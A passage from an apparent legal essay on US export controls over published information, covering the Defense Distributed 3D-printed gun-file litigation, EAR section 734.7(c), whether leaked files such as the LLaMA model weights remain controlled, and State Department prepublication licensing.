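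The hardest objection to answer is that people rarely know p or q. Sometimes they don't need an exact value for p, only whether it is high enough to justify review. With the other numbers unchanged, that threshold is about 0.1% when nobody else is likely to publish, and about 2% when q is 0.95. This helps if everyone agrees that p is far from the threshold, but much less if they disagree about H. If an official sets H at a million, a one-in-a-million chance of hazard is enough to justify review, and few papers in any technical field would be exempt.

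## The 3D-printed gun files and the 2020 exception

The EAR makes only two exceptions to its rule that published information is not controlled, one for encryption and one for gun files. BIS wrote the gun-file exception because of a dispute that began in 2013, when the State Department told a small Texas group to take its files off the internet. The dispute brought several of the last section's questions before judges, including how much it should matter that nobody can recall a file once it is published.

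### The posting and the letter

The group, Defense Distributed, was a nonprofit whose stated aim was to give people everywhere free access to information about 3D printing arms. The fullest early account of the case is in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. From 2012 the group posted files for a trigger guard, two receivers, a rifle magazine and the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made largely of plastic. A receiver is the part of a gun that the other parts attach to. On an AR-15 rifle, the lower receiver is the only part that federal law treats as a firearm, so a buyer may face a background check for it but usually not for the barrel. Federal law let people make their own receivers for personal use, without serial numbers.

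The Liberator attracted a lot of press coverage, and one judge quoted a report that people had downloaded the files "hundreds of thousands of times". That figure does not measure how many people kept the files or printed anything.

On 8 May 2013 the State Department wrote to Defense Distributed that the group might have released technical data without the approval that the ITAR require. The department regarded posting a file where foreigners can download it as an export. It told the group to remove the files while the group applied for a ruling on whether the ITAR covered them. According to Judge Edith Jones, who dissented in the 2016 case, the department had run the munitions controls for nearly forty years without ever trying to enforce them against an internet posting.

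Defense Distributed complied. The department was supposed to answer such applications within 45 days, but it took nearly two years. According to Lawfare, the department decided that six of the original files and several new ones were subject to the ITAR. By then copies of all the original files were on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site outside the department's reach.

### The 2016 ruling

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued in May 2015, according to *The Right to Share Arms?* They argued that the approval requirement was a prior restraint on speech and also violated the Second and Fifth Amendments. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have let them post files while the case continued. To get one, an applicant must show that it is likely to win, that it will suffer irreparable injury without the order, that this injury outweighs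 the harm to the other side, and that the order will not go against the public interest. The trial judge refused because he thought the government's interest in national security outweighed the plaintiffs' interest in publishing.

The Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal to grant the injunction by two votes to one on 20 September 2016. Judge Eugene Davis, writing for the majority, reasoned that wrongly refusing the injunction would stop Defense Distributed from publishing only until the case ended. If the court wrongly granted it, the group would post its new files at once and foreign websites would copy them, so a later ruling for the government would come too late. Davis concluded that permanent harm to national security outweighed temporary harm to constitutional rights.

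This is close to the option-value argument for waiting. Commenting on the ruling at the time, Weinberg praised the majority for understanding that a file stays online even after the original site takes it down.

The argument applies to almost any publication. Releasing information is always hard to undo, and a court's delay is always temporary in theory, so the government would win this comparison nearly every time unless the court also asked how large the harm would be. The majority did address the size of the harm. Judge Jones had observed that the world was already "awash with small arms", and Davis replied that it was not yet awash with the ability to make untraceable guns with virtually no technical skill. But he relied mostly on the State Department's assertion that its interest was very strong.

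Defense Distributed also objected that its original files were already on The Pirate Bay. In the last section's formula, q was close to 1 for those files, so stopping the group from posting them protected almost nobody. Davis answered that the injunction the group sought would also cover files it had not yet released, including some for a computer-controlled milling machine that it sold. That is a good answer for the new files but not for the old ones, and Davis did not discuss a narrower injunction limited to the old ones.

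Jones thought the majority had avoided the main question of whether the government could require permission to post the files at all. In her view, the State Department's position appeared to violate the export statute and the First Amendment, and it was an irrational reading of the department's own regulations. She pointed out that the files were unclassified, that the internet was full of technical information about lethal devices, and that the supposedly temporary harm had already lasted more than three years.

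The majority took no position on any of those questions. In March 2017 the full Fifth Circuit declined to rehear the case (*On Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, 2017). The vote was nine to five, according to The Truth About Guns, a gun news site. In her dissent, available on FindLaw, Judge Jennifer Elrod accused the panel of treating the words "national security" as a magic spell. The panel's ruling therefore decided only that Defense Distributed had to wait, and left open whether the State Department could have stopped the posting permanently.

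### The settlement and the states' suits

The government gave up its position before any court answered that question. In November 2017 the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court not to hear the case, citing rule changes that the State and Commerce Departments were planning (*Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, 2017). In April 2018 government lawyers were still arguing that 3D-printed weapons posed unique threats to world peace and national security. The parties settled later that month, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law (2019). The State Department agreed to modify the Munitions List temporarily to let Defense Distributed distribute its files immediately, and to write a letter authorising it to publish certain files online.

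Eight states and the District of Columbia then sued the State Department in federal court in Seattle. The court blocked the change, so the files stayed on the Munitions List.

A broader attempt followed on 23 January 2020, when the State and Commerce Departments published a pair of rules that moved most non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms up to .50 calibre from the ITAR to the EAR. *Departments of State and Commerce Issue Final Rules Amending Export Regulations*, from the law firm Wiley, describes this as the end of a nine-year effort to transfer to Commerce items that give the United States no critical military advantage. The rules were also to move the technology for making the guns. BIS added section 734.7(c) because anyone could otherwise have ended federal control over the printable files by posting them on an open website.

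Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the transfer. On 6 March 2020, three days before the rules took effect, Judge Richard Jones in Seattle ordered the State Department to keep its existing controls on technical data and software directly related to making guns or gun parts with a 3D printer. So when Commerce took over export controls on the guns, the files stayed under State's control for more than a year.

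The government appealed, and on 27 April 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order by two votes to one in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021). According to Courthouse News Service, the majority concluded that courts have no authority to review such rule changes. A letter from Senator Markey's office to President Biden pointed out that the court had not considered whether the transfer was good policy.

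The decision took effect on 26 May 2021, when the Ninth Circuit issued its mandate, the formal notice that puts an appeal ruling into force. BIS announced in the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) that files meeting the conditions in section 734.7(c) were subject to the EAR from that day.

Gun-control groups opposed the transfer, and Everytown (2021) urged the State Department to act before the ruling took effect. The groups were right that the EAR control less than the ITAR did. The State Department had claimed control over any unapproved release of technical data about these firearms, in any form. Under the EAR, anyone may publish an ordinary gun drawing. Only the files described in section 734.7(c) need permission, but the Commerce rules for those files are very strict.

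### What section 734.7(c) covers

According to the text on eCFR, the exception applies to software or technology only if all of these are true:

- it is for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver
- the firearm, frame or receiver falls under ECCN 0A501, 0A506, 0A507 or 0A509
- someone has made it available by posting it on the internet
- it is in an electronic format, such as AMF (a file format for 3D printers) or G-code (a language for instructing machine tools)
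- it is ready for insertion into a machine that would use it to make the frame, receiver or complete firearm.

A file that meets these conditions remains subject to the EAR even though the public can download it. BIS explained in its *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021) that anyone who wants to post such a file needs a licence first and cannot rely on any licence exception. It reasoned that an open posting releases the file to every country at once, including embargoed ones, and to everyone on the government's restricted lists. For the same reason, BIS reviews applications under a "policy of denial", its most restrictive standard. Normally, by contrast, an export that makes information public needs no licence.

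The exception covers only files for frames, receivers and complete firearms, so it would not cover the trigger guard and magazine files that Defense Distributed posted in 2013. It also leaves out shotguns. The 2020 version referred only to ECCN 0A501, but BIS had classified shotguns under 0A502, which has still not been added to the exception.

BIS added the other three codes on 30 April 2024. It had moved semi-automatic rifles and pistols into their own entries that year, so without the amendment the exception would no longer have covered some files because their codes had changed. The amendment did not change the conditions on internet posting, electronic format or readiness for use in a machine.

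The effect of those conditions is easier to see in particular cases.

A printed book of gun drawings is published in the ordinary way, not posted on the internet or released in an electronic format, so its author may send it abroad without a licence. This appears to be true even if the book contains every line of a machine-ready file. A reader who typed those lines into a computer and posted the result would need a licence.

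Computer-aided design (CAD) files are a harder case because they describe the shape of an object, and a printer often cannot use them until another program has converted them. BIS considers a CAD file covered if software can turn it into machine instructions with "no or minimal" further input from the operator, but not if a skilled person has to interpret the drawing and supply what is missing. BIS has not defined "minimal", but it offers to classify individual files for people who are unsure. As conversion software improves, the exception may come to cover drawings that were once safe to post, without any change in the regulation.

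BIS says that section 734.7(c) concerns only internet posting and that the ordinary export rules cover other transfers, including email. Emailing a controlled gun file to a foreign national may therefore need a licence, though BIS makes an exception for Canadians in the United States or Canada. A company that posts a machine-ready receiver file still cannot email it freely, unlike the company with the manufacturing manual.

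BIS's answer about email leaves a gap. Section 734.7(a) counts unlimited distribution "in any form" as publication, and the gun exception applies only to internet posting. Someone who mailed memory sticks to anyone in the world who asked might therefore argue that the files were published and outside the EAR. BIS would probably dispute this. When asked about posting one part of a file and supplying the rest separately, it pointed out that it can punish evasion.

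A publisher can also restrict its website to people in the United States and Canada. BIS expects the publisher to know its users' locations and nationalities, and having them tick a box is not enough. If the publisher checks properly, the exception does not apply to the people it lets in. But a site that screens its users may not be open to the public. If it isn't, its files were never published and the EAR still cover them.

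### Files that people had already copied

According to BIS, a file that meets the conditions of the 2020 exception is subject to the EAR no matter when it was posted or how many times it has been downloaded. Anyone who reposts such a file needs a separate licence, even if BIS has already licensed someone else to post it.

BIS therefore kept legal control over these files, but it could do little about the copies on foreign websites. In 2021, someone abroad could probably find the Liberator file as easily as before the transfer.

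The rules do seem to have changed Defense Distributed's own behaviour. According to *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a ruling by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, the company resumed publication on its website in 2020. It now screens visitors, excludes people outside the United States and sends the files by encrypted transmission. New files are therefore restricted at first, but any American customer can still pass one on. That would be illegal if the recipient were a foreigner without a licence, but hard for BIS to detect.

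It is hard to establish whether BIS has ever licensed or punished a posting under section 734.7(c). BIS's guidance dates from the month it took over the files, so it contains no record of later cases. In it, BIS did say that the State Department had authorised none of the files that meet the conditions. That seems inconsistent with the letter promised in the 2018 settlement, though the Seattle court had blocked that settlement's effects. The Third Circuit's account of Defense Distributed's business mentions neither a BIS licence nor a BIS penalty. This is weak evidence that there were none, because BIS does not usually publish its licensing decisions and a warning letter might never become public. Given the policy of denial, probably few people have applied.

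### New Jersey, California and the Third Circuit

Export rules do not stop Americans from giving gun files to other Americans, but some states have tried to. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened Defense Distributed with legal action under the state's nuisance and negligence laws unless it stopped publishing printable-gun files for use by New Jersey residents. The company took the files off its site by the end of the month. From August to November it mailed them to customers on memory sticks and cards instead.

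That November the New Jersey legislature made it a crime to distribute such files, by any means, to a person in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers CAD files and other digital models that "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a firearm, receiver, magazine or component. It is broader than section 734.7(c) in most ways, because it includes magazines and other parts, covers memory sticks and email as well as websites, and applies even when the recipient is American. It is narrower in that its distribution ban mentions only 3D printers, while the federal exception also covers milling machines.

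Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation challenged the law. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes how the case went through several courts before the Third Circuit ruled. The parties spent much of that time disputing where the case should be heard. In 2021, a Texas judge transferred the claims against New Jersey to a federal court in that state. The Fifth Circuit decided in 2022 that he had been wrong to do so, but it had no power to bring the case back, and the New Jersey court declined to return it.

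In 2023 the New Jersey court dismissed the case because the complaint did not explain enough about the files. The court invited the plaintiffs to add the missing facts, but they refused because they wanted a ruling that all computer code is protected speech.

The Third Circuit rejected that claim unanimously on 12 February 2026. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but that a person who relies on it must show that the particular use of the code expresses or communicates ideas. Code that is purely functional, with no expressive purpose, use or intent, has no First Amendment coverage. Courts must look at several things together:

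- the technical nature of the code, such as whether humans can read it
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom, including whether the recipient is a machine
- what the code is for
- what, if anything, it communicates.

Krause compared purely functional code to a car engine. She also argued that an act does not become speech just because it can teach something, since robbing a bank can teach bank robbery, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it.

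The court did not decide whether gun files are speech. The complaint listed many types of file, including plain text about gun laws, and did not say which could program a printer, so the judges could not tell which files the law restricted. Krause expressly left the properties of CAD files and machine-ready files for another case. Everytown Law (2026) presented the decision as finding no constitutional barrier to regulating such files, which goes further than the court did.

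The appeals judges also rejected the plaintiffs' other arguments. They found that the phrase "may be used" was not too vague for a criminal law, and that the plaintiffs could not bring a Second Amendment claim because none of them had alleged that the law stopped them from printing a gun.

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April 2026 (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take the case and decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative computer code "without more", or only if there are additional signs of expressiveness (Defense Distributed, 2026). They also raised the dispute about the transfer from Texas.

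According to Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Court asked it to, and a single justice can prompt such a request. The state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November 2026, as the Supreme Court's docket for *No. 26-184* (2026) shows. The request does not mean the Court will hear the case.

California is also moving against gun-printing code, so a Supreme Court ruling for Defense Distributed could affect states other than New Jersey. *Newly Composed Third Circuit Issues Decision in NJ Case Regarding 3D Files*, on the gun-rights site News2A, links to coverage that describes California's effort as an attempt to ban protected speech.

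Defense Distributed won a separate case, about physical gun parts, in August 2026. Clements (2026), in *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era 'ghost gun' restrictions*, reports that a Texas judge blocked the government from enforcing against the plaintiffs a 2022 federal rule on kits and partly finished frames and receivers. The ruling does not change section 734.7(c) or the New Jersey law on files.

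### Whether the form of the file is a defensible line

The exception depends on a file's form, so the same design can be free to publish as a drawing in a book but need a licence as a file ready for a printer. The best reason for this is that someone with a drawing of a receiver still has to know how to make one, while someone with the file and a suitable machine needs to know much less. Davis made this point about untraceable guns. The exception also doesn't cover books, lectures or ordinary drawings, so it restricts much less speech than the State Department did when it claimed control over all technical data about these weapons.

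The Third Circuit's reasoning gives the line some legal support, because a file that a printer uses directly is more like a tool than a drawing is. Krause cited an older case that treated an aeronautical chart as a kind of product, although it conveys information, and a book about mushrooms as expression. But the form of a file does not settle how people use it, since an engineer could send a machine-ready file to a colleague to discuss the design. Defense Distributed argued in its complaint that its files produce nothing automatically and are "mere information stores", because someone still has to put them into a machine.

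Other courts have been more willing to treat code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. Krause thought the comparison failed because a score has no purely functional use. Even under the Sixth Circuit's approach, the government can regulate code for what it does if the rule passes a court's scrutiny. The Second Circuit upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs, even though it accepted that the code was speech. If the Supreme Court sides with Defense Distributed, courts would have to examine section 734.7(c) more closely, but the section might survive.

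The practical objection is stronger. Any distinction between a drawing and a machine-ready file depends on how much work it takes to convert one into the other, and BIS has already had to extend the exception to CAD files that software can convert with little help. Once software can do the same with a scanned page from a book, BIS will have to either control drawings too or accept that people can easily get around the exception. The distinction is also hard to apply to hazards that do not involve a machine. A written procedure that a trained chemist follows by hand has no machine-ready version, so BIS would have to define an exception for it by its content.

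## Whether a leak ends control

Defense Distributed posted its own files, but other controlled files are leaked by people who had no right to post them, such as a hacker, an employee who copies a folder to the wrong server, or a customer who breaks a confidentiality agreement. The State Department and BIS proposed new definitions on the same day in June 2015 that treated such leaks differently. State wanted leaked military data to stay under control. BIS's definition, now part of the EAR, has no condition about who released the information or whether they had permission.

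### The State Department's 2015 proposal

The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed a definition of "public domain" that began almost word for word like BIS's definition of "published". It then added a paragraph, absent from BIS's definition, that excluded technical data made public without approval from State or another US authority. Leaked data would therefore have remained technical data even if thousands of people had downloaded it.

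State also proposed that people who pass on leaked data would violate the ITAR if, and only if, they knew that someone had made the data public without authorisation. Suppose a blogger finds a drawing of a missile part on an engineering forum and emails it to a friend in Norway. He would violate the ITAR if he had read that a hacker stole the drawing, but not if he believed that the manufacturer had released it with permission.

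The rule would have applied to foreigners as well as Americans. It would have covered exporting the data, moving it between or within foreign countries, and making it public again, but not reading it. An engineer who knew about the leak could still have broken the rule by discussing the drawing with a Canadian colleague in the same office, since that would be a deemed export.

State explained that the government could tell a person that the original release was unauthorised and that passing the data on would be a violation. Anyone who kept re-posting the file after receiving an official letter could therefore have been treated as doing so knowingly. Such letters might have worked on large American websites, but they would have been a slow way to deal with a file that had many hosts, and each one would have confirmed that the file was genuine.

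The knowledge condition protects people least when a leak is famous. Anyone who forwards a document from a front-page story knows it was leaked, so the ban would have applied most widely to the documents that were already hardest to contain. Few people would know the origin of a document from an obscure leak, and the government would have to find the rest and write to them before the ban covered them.

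BIS reported receiving thirty comments that objected to a provision in State's definition of "public domain" that BIS's definition lacked. BIS did not name the provision, but it was almost certainly the approval requirement, because the two definitions otherwise nearly match. BIS did not respond to the objections because they concerned the ITAR.

### What the ITAR say now

The State Department has not adopted the proposal on leaks. In an interim rule, the department (2016) revised the definition of "export", added a definition of "release", and left the other definitions proposed in 2015 to separate rulemakings. It also dropped a proposed paragraph that would have listed making technical data available on the internet as a kind of export, but said that its existing controls remained in place.

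The old definition of "public domain" therefore still applies. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) listed the routes into the public domain before the proposal, and the same list appeared in February 2026 in *§ 120.34* on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations. The definition was in section 120.11 until the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) reorganised the definitions.

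Information is in the public domain under this section if it is published and generally available to the public through one of eight routes, including bookstores, subscriptions, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. Only the seventh route, public release "in any form", expressly requires approval by the government department or agency concerned. That route best fits a website, so a stolen file posted online without approval does not qualify.

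The answer is less clear if a newspaper prints the stolen data, because newspapers are sold at newsstands and the newsstand route does not mention approval. State maintains that the newspaper needed approval before it printed the data. Under that position the newspaper is liable, but it remains unclear whether a reader may send the article abroad.

State's failure to adopt the proposal also leaves innocent people with less protection. Under the proposal, passing on leaked data would expressly have been a violation only if the person knew about the leak. Without that rule, someone who forwards leaked data in good faith has to rely partly on State's restraint, because civil penalties do not require wilfulness.

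The definition of "public domain" could still change. PolicyRisk's *State Dept Seeks Comments on Secret Defense Export Form* lists a State Department notice inviting comments, until 30 November 2026, on the Munitions List and "Related Definitions". It is unclear from the notice's title whether "public domain" is one of those definitions.

### The EAR and answer A(4)

Section 734.7(a), in the eCFR text of August 2026, does not require publication to be authorised. BIS has made exceptions for encryption software and gun files, but not for stolen files.

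However, BIS agreed in 2016 that the definition does not seem to address postings by someone other than the rightful owner, and left them to other laws. BIS may have meant that a leak counts as publication and that other laws punish the leaker, or it may have meant only that the definition leaves the question open.

The first reading is more likely. BIS and State drafted their definitions together and published a side-by-side comparison, so BIS knew that State's draft had an approval requirement and its own did not. It also kept its definition despite the warnings about abuse.

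Under the older answer about the Department of Energy grant, numbered A(4) in the 2011 edition, breaking the grant's clearance terms exposed the author to sanctions under other laws but likewise did not bring the paper under the EAR. In answer B(6), the Bureau of Industry and Security took the same approach to conference papers, which authors could send abroad "even if the release of the paper violates any agreements" with their government sponsor.

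BIS rewrote the regulations in 2016 and no longer prints these answers with them. The reasoning in A(4) still fits the current text, because the terms of a grant do not affect whether a paper counts as published under section 734.7(a).

However, A(4) is about an author publishing her own work, so it does not settle what happens when a thief publishes someone else's. The wording of section 734.7(a) supports the same result in that case, but a company that knows a document is stolen would be wise to ask BIS for an advisory opinion before exporting it.

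### Who is responsible for the theft

Even if posting a stolen file ends control over it, the theft may already have violated the EAR. Under section 734.15(b) (CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*), anyone who causes a release of technology to himself or someone else needs the same authorisation as for an export to that recipient. On this basis, BIS considers the hacker responsible for the release, not the unwitting company. The hacker is liable even if he did not know that the technology was controlled.

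BIS compared the company to an exporter whose customer later re-exports a machine. But the company is liable if it conspired with the hacker, or if it put the technology in the database knowing that the hacker would take it without a required licence. An employee who gives away a password is liable if he knows that this will result in an unlicensed release.

These rules leave a gap for American insiders. An American employee who copies a controlled file inside the United States is not exporting it. If he then posts it on an open website, the posting is an export, but it also makes the file public, and the EAR do not cover public information. He may therefore end control over the file without breaching the EAR. He could still face up to ten years in prison under federal law for stealing a trade secret.

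A stolen file is still subject to the EAR if the thief sells it privately to one foreign buyer, and each further transfer may need a licence. It probably stops being subject to the EAR if he posts it for everyone.

Suppose an employee leaves a controlled manual on an open web page by mistake, and the company removes it an hour later. Section 734.7 does not require intent or a minimum period, so the company could argue that it has published the manual and can now email it to anyone. BIS might reply that an unlinked page that nobody could find was never available to the public. Under the ITAR, the mistake is a violation. State explained in 2015 that posting technical data without authorisation breaks the rules even if the person posting it does not know that any foreigner will read it.

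State is also stricter about access. It explained in 2016 that someone who gives a foreign person physical access to technical data is the exporter, and is responsible, if the foreign person views the data as a result.

The following table compares how State's proposal and the EAR text treat a hypothetical case. A foreign hacker takes an unclassified file from an American company and gives it to an accomplice, who posts it. One person reposts it knowing that it was stolen, another reposts it without knowing, and a foreign engineer downloads it. The file needs a licence for every foreign person in the example.

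| Person | State's 2015 proposal for the ITAR (not adopted) | The EAR text |
|---|---|---|
| Thief | Violation | Violation, even if he did not know that the file was controlled |
| First poster | Violation | Probably no violation in the posting itself; other laws may punish it |
| Knowing re-poster | Violation | No violation, because the file is no longer subject to the EAR |
| Innocent re-poster | No violation unless he learns that the release was unauthorised and shares the file again | No violation |
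| Foreign downloader | Probably no violation in reading the file; violation if he knowingly passes it on | No violation, and he may pass the file on |

The EAR column assumes that an unauthorised posting counts as publication. If it does not, the last four people would still be handling a controlled file, and the innocent re-poster would not have the protection that State proposed.

### Leaked secrets

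Classified documents stay classified after a leak unless an official with the authority to declassify them does so. Executive Order 13526 provides that unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information. A leaked classified document therefore cannot count as published under section 734.7(a).

A practical reason for this rule is that readers may not know whether a leaked document is genuine, and a government that treated it as open would be confirming its authenticity. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022). Journalists and foreign courts had already reported that the CIA had run a detention site in Poland, but the Court let the government refuse to confirm or deny the site's existence because official confirmation could itself harm national security.

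The rule mainly affects people with security clearances, who must keep protecting a document even after a newspaper has published it. The Espionage Act also covers some disclosures by people without clearances, but prosecutors have rarely used it against publishers. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information.

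State's proposal would have brought unclassified military data closer to this system. But readers can usually recognize classified documents by their markings. An unclassified engineering drawing may have no marking, and many engineers could not tell whether it was on the Munitions List, let alone whether someone had approved its release.

### What *Bartnicki v. Vopper* protects

The leading Supreme Court case on publishing material that someone else obtained illegally is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). During a dispute over teachers' pay in Pennsylvania, an unknown person secretly recorded a mobile phone call between two union officials, in which one of them talked about blowing off the porches of school board members. A local critic of the union found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to Vopper, a radio host, who broadcast it. Federal law prohibited anyone from disclosing a call they knew,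 or had reason to know, was illegally intercepted.

The Court ruled six to three that the First Amendment protected the broadcast, even assuming that Vopper had reason to know the recording was illegal. He had not taken part in the interception, he had obtained the tape lawfully, and the call concerned a matter of public interest.

This weakens the knowledge test in State's proposal, since knowing that a file was leaked may not be enough to make publishing it punishable. The government also argued in *Bartnicki* that punishing publishers would discourage interception. The Court answered that the normal way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it, and that it would be remarkable to suppress a law-abiding person's speech to deter someone else's crime.

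The decision does not protect the thief or a publisher who helped him. The Court expressly left open whether the government could punish the disclosure of trade secrets, and a stolen factory manual looks more like a trade secret than like the union officials' call. Two of the six justices in the majority, whose votes were needed, wrote separately to stress that the ruling was narrow. A reporter who publishes leaked test results showing that a missile is unsafe would therefore have a strong argument under *Bartnicki*, much stronger than that of a person who reposts the missile's production drawings so that others can build it.

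### Leaked AI models

In February 2023, the technology company Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta approved applicants one by one and licensed the weights for non-commercial research. Under the license, recipients could not share the weights with the public. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta had some copies taken down, but the weights were already spreading through a file-sharing network.

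Before the leak, LLaMA's weights were clearly not published, because Meta chose who received them and on what terms. Whether the leak published them depends on which restrictions count under section 734.7(a).

One argument is that the weights remained restricted after the leak, because Meta never dropped its licence terms and a promise not to share a file normally keeps it subject to the EAR. If a recipient's breach could remove that restriction, a confidentiality agreement would keep information under the EAR only until somebody broke it.

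The better argument is that the leak published the weights. Meta's licence bound the researchers who had accepted it, but once the 4chan link was public, anyone could download the files and pass them on without agreeing to any terms. That is close to the ordinary meaning of being available to the public without restriction. BIS does not count copyright as a restriction on dissemination, and it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights at all.

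Nobody had to decide in 2023 whether the LLaMA leak ended export control, because the Commerce Control List had no entry for model weights until BIS created ECCN 4E091 in January 2025. If LLaMA had needed an export licence, one approved researcher could probably have ended that requirement by posting the weights online.

In a similar leak in January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. He did not demand its removal, and suggested that the user might credit Mistral. When an owner knows about a leak and leaves the file online, it is harder to argue that the file is still restricted.

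The same question would matter much more for a model the government had decided to control. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models. If a thief had posted the weights of either one on an open website, the text of section 734.7(a) suggests that those weights would no longer have been subject to the EAR. Anthropic could then have lawfully sent them to foreign customers, which it could not have done the day before. To keep the weights controlled, BIS would have had to write an exception, as it did for gun files.

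File-sharing programs of the kind used for LLaMA normally upload pieces of a file to other users while they download the rest. A person who knew about the leak and downloaded the weights this way would also have been distributing them, perhaps without realising it, which would have been a problem under a rule like State's.

### Choosing between the two rules

An obvious objection to the EAR text is that it rewards theft. Someone with no right to a file can remove it from export control by publishing it, while the company that owns the file must comply with the controls until then. A company that wanted to supply a forbidden customer might arrange a leak.

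Ending control after a leak rewards leakers less than it seems to. A thief who wants money will usually sell the file privately, because publishing it destroys its sale value, and a file sold privately stays subject to the EAR. Someone who leaks for political reasons is unlikely to care whether others need a licence to email the file afterwards. A company that staged a leak would give its process to all its competitors and risk prosecution for conspiracy or evasion. The main beneficiaries are people who had nothing to do with the theft, including foreign buyers who could not have obtained the file lawfully.

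State's rule denies leakers the power to end control, and defence companies would have to keep protecting leaked designs. But it would mainly restrict people who obey US law, while a foreign arms maker could download a leaked file and ignore the rule. In the formula from the earlier section, q is close to 1 for a file that many strangers already have, so stopping one more American from sending it prevents little harm. The rule would also burden journalists, teachers and engineers, who would have to find out where public documents came from or avoid them.

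The case for continued control is strongest in the first hours after a leak, when few people have the file and a website may still remove it. BIS could use the test described earlier for reclassifying documents and treat a leaked file as unpublished while its owner can reasonably recover the copies. Someone who came across the file could not tell whether it met that test, so the rule should bind only the owner, the leaker, and people notified of the leak.

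BIS could also close the gap for American insiders by making it a violation to post controlled technology that the poster had stolen or had promised to keep secret. This would punish the leaker without restricting everyone who later finds the file. It would also be the first EAR control on publishing anything other than encryption and gun files, so BIS would have to word the rule narrowly enough to exclude scientists who merely break the terms of a grant.

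## How prepublication licensing works

Under prepublication licensing, the government decides before release, when a refusal can still keep information from spreading. The United States already requires some form of permission to publish military technical data, much of defence contractors' work, intelligence employees' writing and nuclear weapons information. Contractors and intelligence employees accepted this requirement in exchange for money or access to secrets. The rules on military technical data and nuclear weapons information can also apply to people who have never dealt with the government.

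### Military technical data

Under the ITAR, authors must follow the same steps as arms exporters. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, wrote in *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020) that a person must register with the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls and obtain a licence before releasing technical data to any foreign person. Even a single export requires registration. The State Department can refuse a licence for reasons of world peace, national security or foreign policy, or whenever refusal "is otherwise advisable". The regulations also exclude licensing decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court.

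An author may not know whether a document counts as technical data. She can ask the State Department for a ruling, but Defense Distributed waited nearly two years for one.

State's 2015 proposal on leaks would also have spelled out who can approve a first release. The State Department named four sources of approval:

- the department itself
- the Defense Department's Office of Security Review
- a government contracting authority with the power to allow publication
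- any other US official with that power.

The duty would have covered conference talks, trade shows, books, journal articles and internet posts, but not the results of fundamental research, general principles commonly taught in schools, or information in patents.

State maintained that these requirements were "not new", reasoning that unpublished technical data is controlled and that giving it to the public also gives it to foreigners. That is a fair reading of the rules when someone posts a private missile drawing online, but it is much less convincing for the other routes into the public domain, since the regulation mentions approval for only one of the eight.

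The government had also argued in court against the view that publication requires its approval. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls on encryption, which was then on the Munitions List. A State Department official had told him that putting technical data in a public library without approval could be a violation. According to the trade lawyer Clif Burns in Export Law Blog's *That Was Then; This is Now* (2015), Bernstein argued that the rules therefore meant nothing could enter the public domain without the government's consent. The government's lawyers called this "by far the most un-reasonable interpretation of the provision".

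An older version of the ITAR had a footnote that made anyone who wanted to publish technical data responsible for getting approval. State removed the footnote when it rewrote the regulations in 1984. Christopher Stagg, an export control lawyer whose firm sued State over the 2015 proposal, relied on this history in his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2017), which argued that the government was ignoring the repeal of its own licensing requirement.

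### The objections and what became of the proposal

Rawlings, McPherson and DeCrappeo (2015) commented in *ITAR Amendment* for three associations representing more than 200 universities. They asked the State Department to withdraw the proposed approval provision or limit it substantially. They could not see how data already in libraries could be outside the public domain, and they noted that the provision had no time limit and also covered work the government had not funded. They also asked who would be responsible when a file passed through several people.

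The universities objected most strongly, however, to a different clause, which would have removed a project's fundamental research status if a sponsor could check the paper for its own confidential information. Almost all university agreements with industry allow such checks, which usually take 30 to 60 days. The universities could accept a short delay, but not the need for export licences for every foreign student on the project.

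Gun owners objected because the Munitions List then covered ordinary firearms. *Freedom Advocates, Pro-Gun Senators Unite to Oppose the Obama Administration's Attempt* (2015), from NRA-ILA, the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, describes how the group urged gunsmiths, hobbyists and people who load their own ammunition to file comments. Two Republican senators, Grassley and Johnson, accepted that restricting exports of information about high-powered weaponry had benefits, but thought the scheme appeared to act as a prior restraint. In the Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations Violate First Amendment*, a lawyer for the group warned that a rule this vague would let officials target any unpopular speaker. In *State and Commerce Publish Much Anticipated Proposed Rules Revising Certain ITAR* (2015), the law firm Wiley reported "grumbling"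 from industry.

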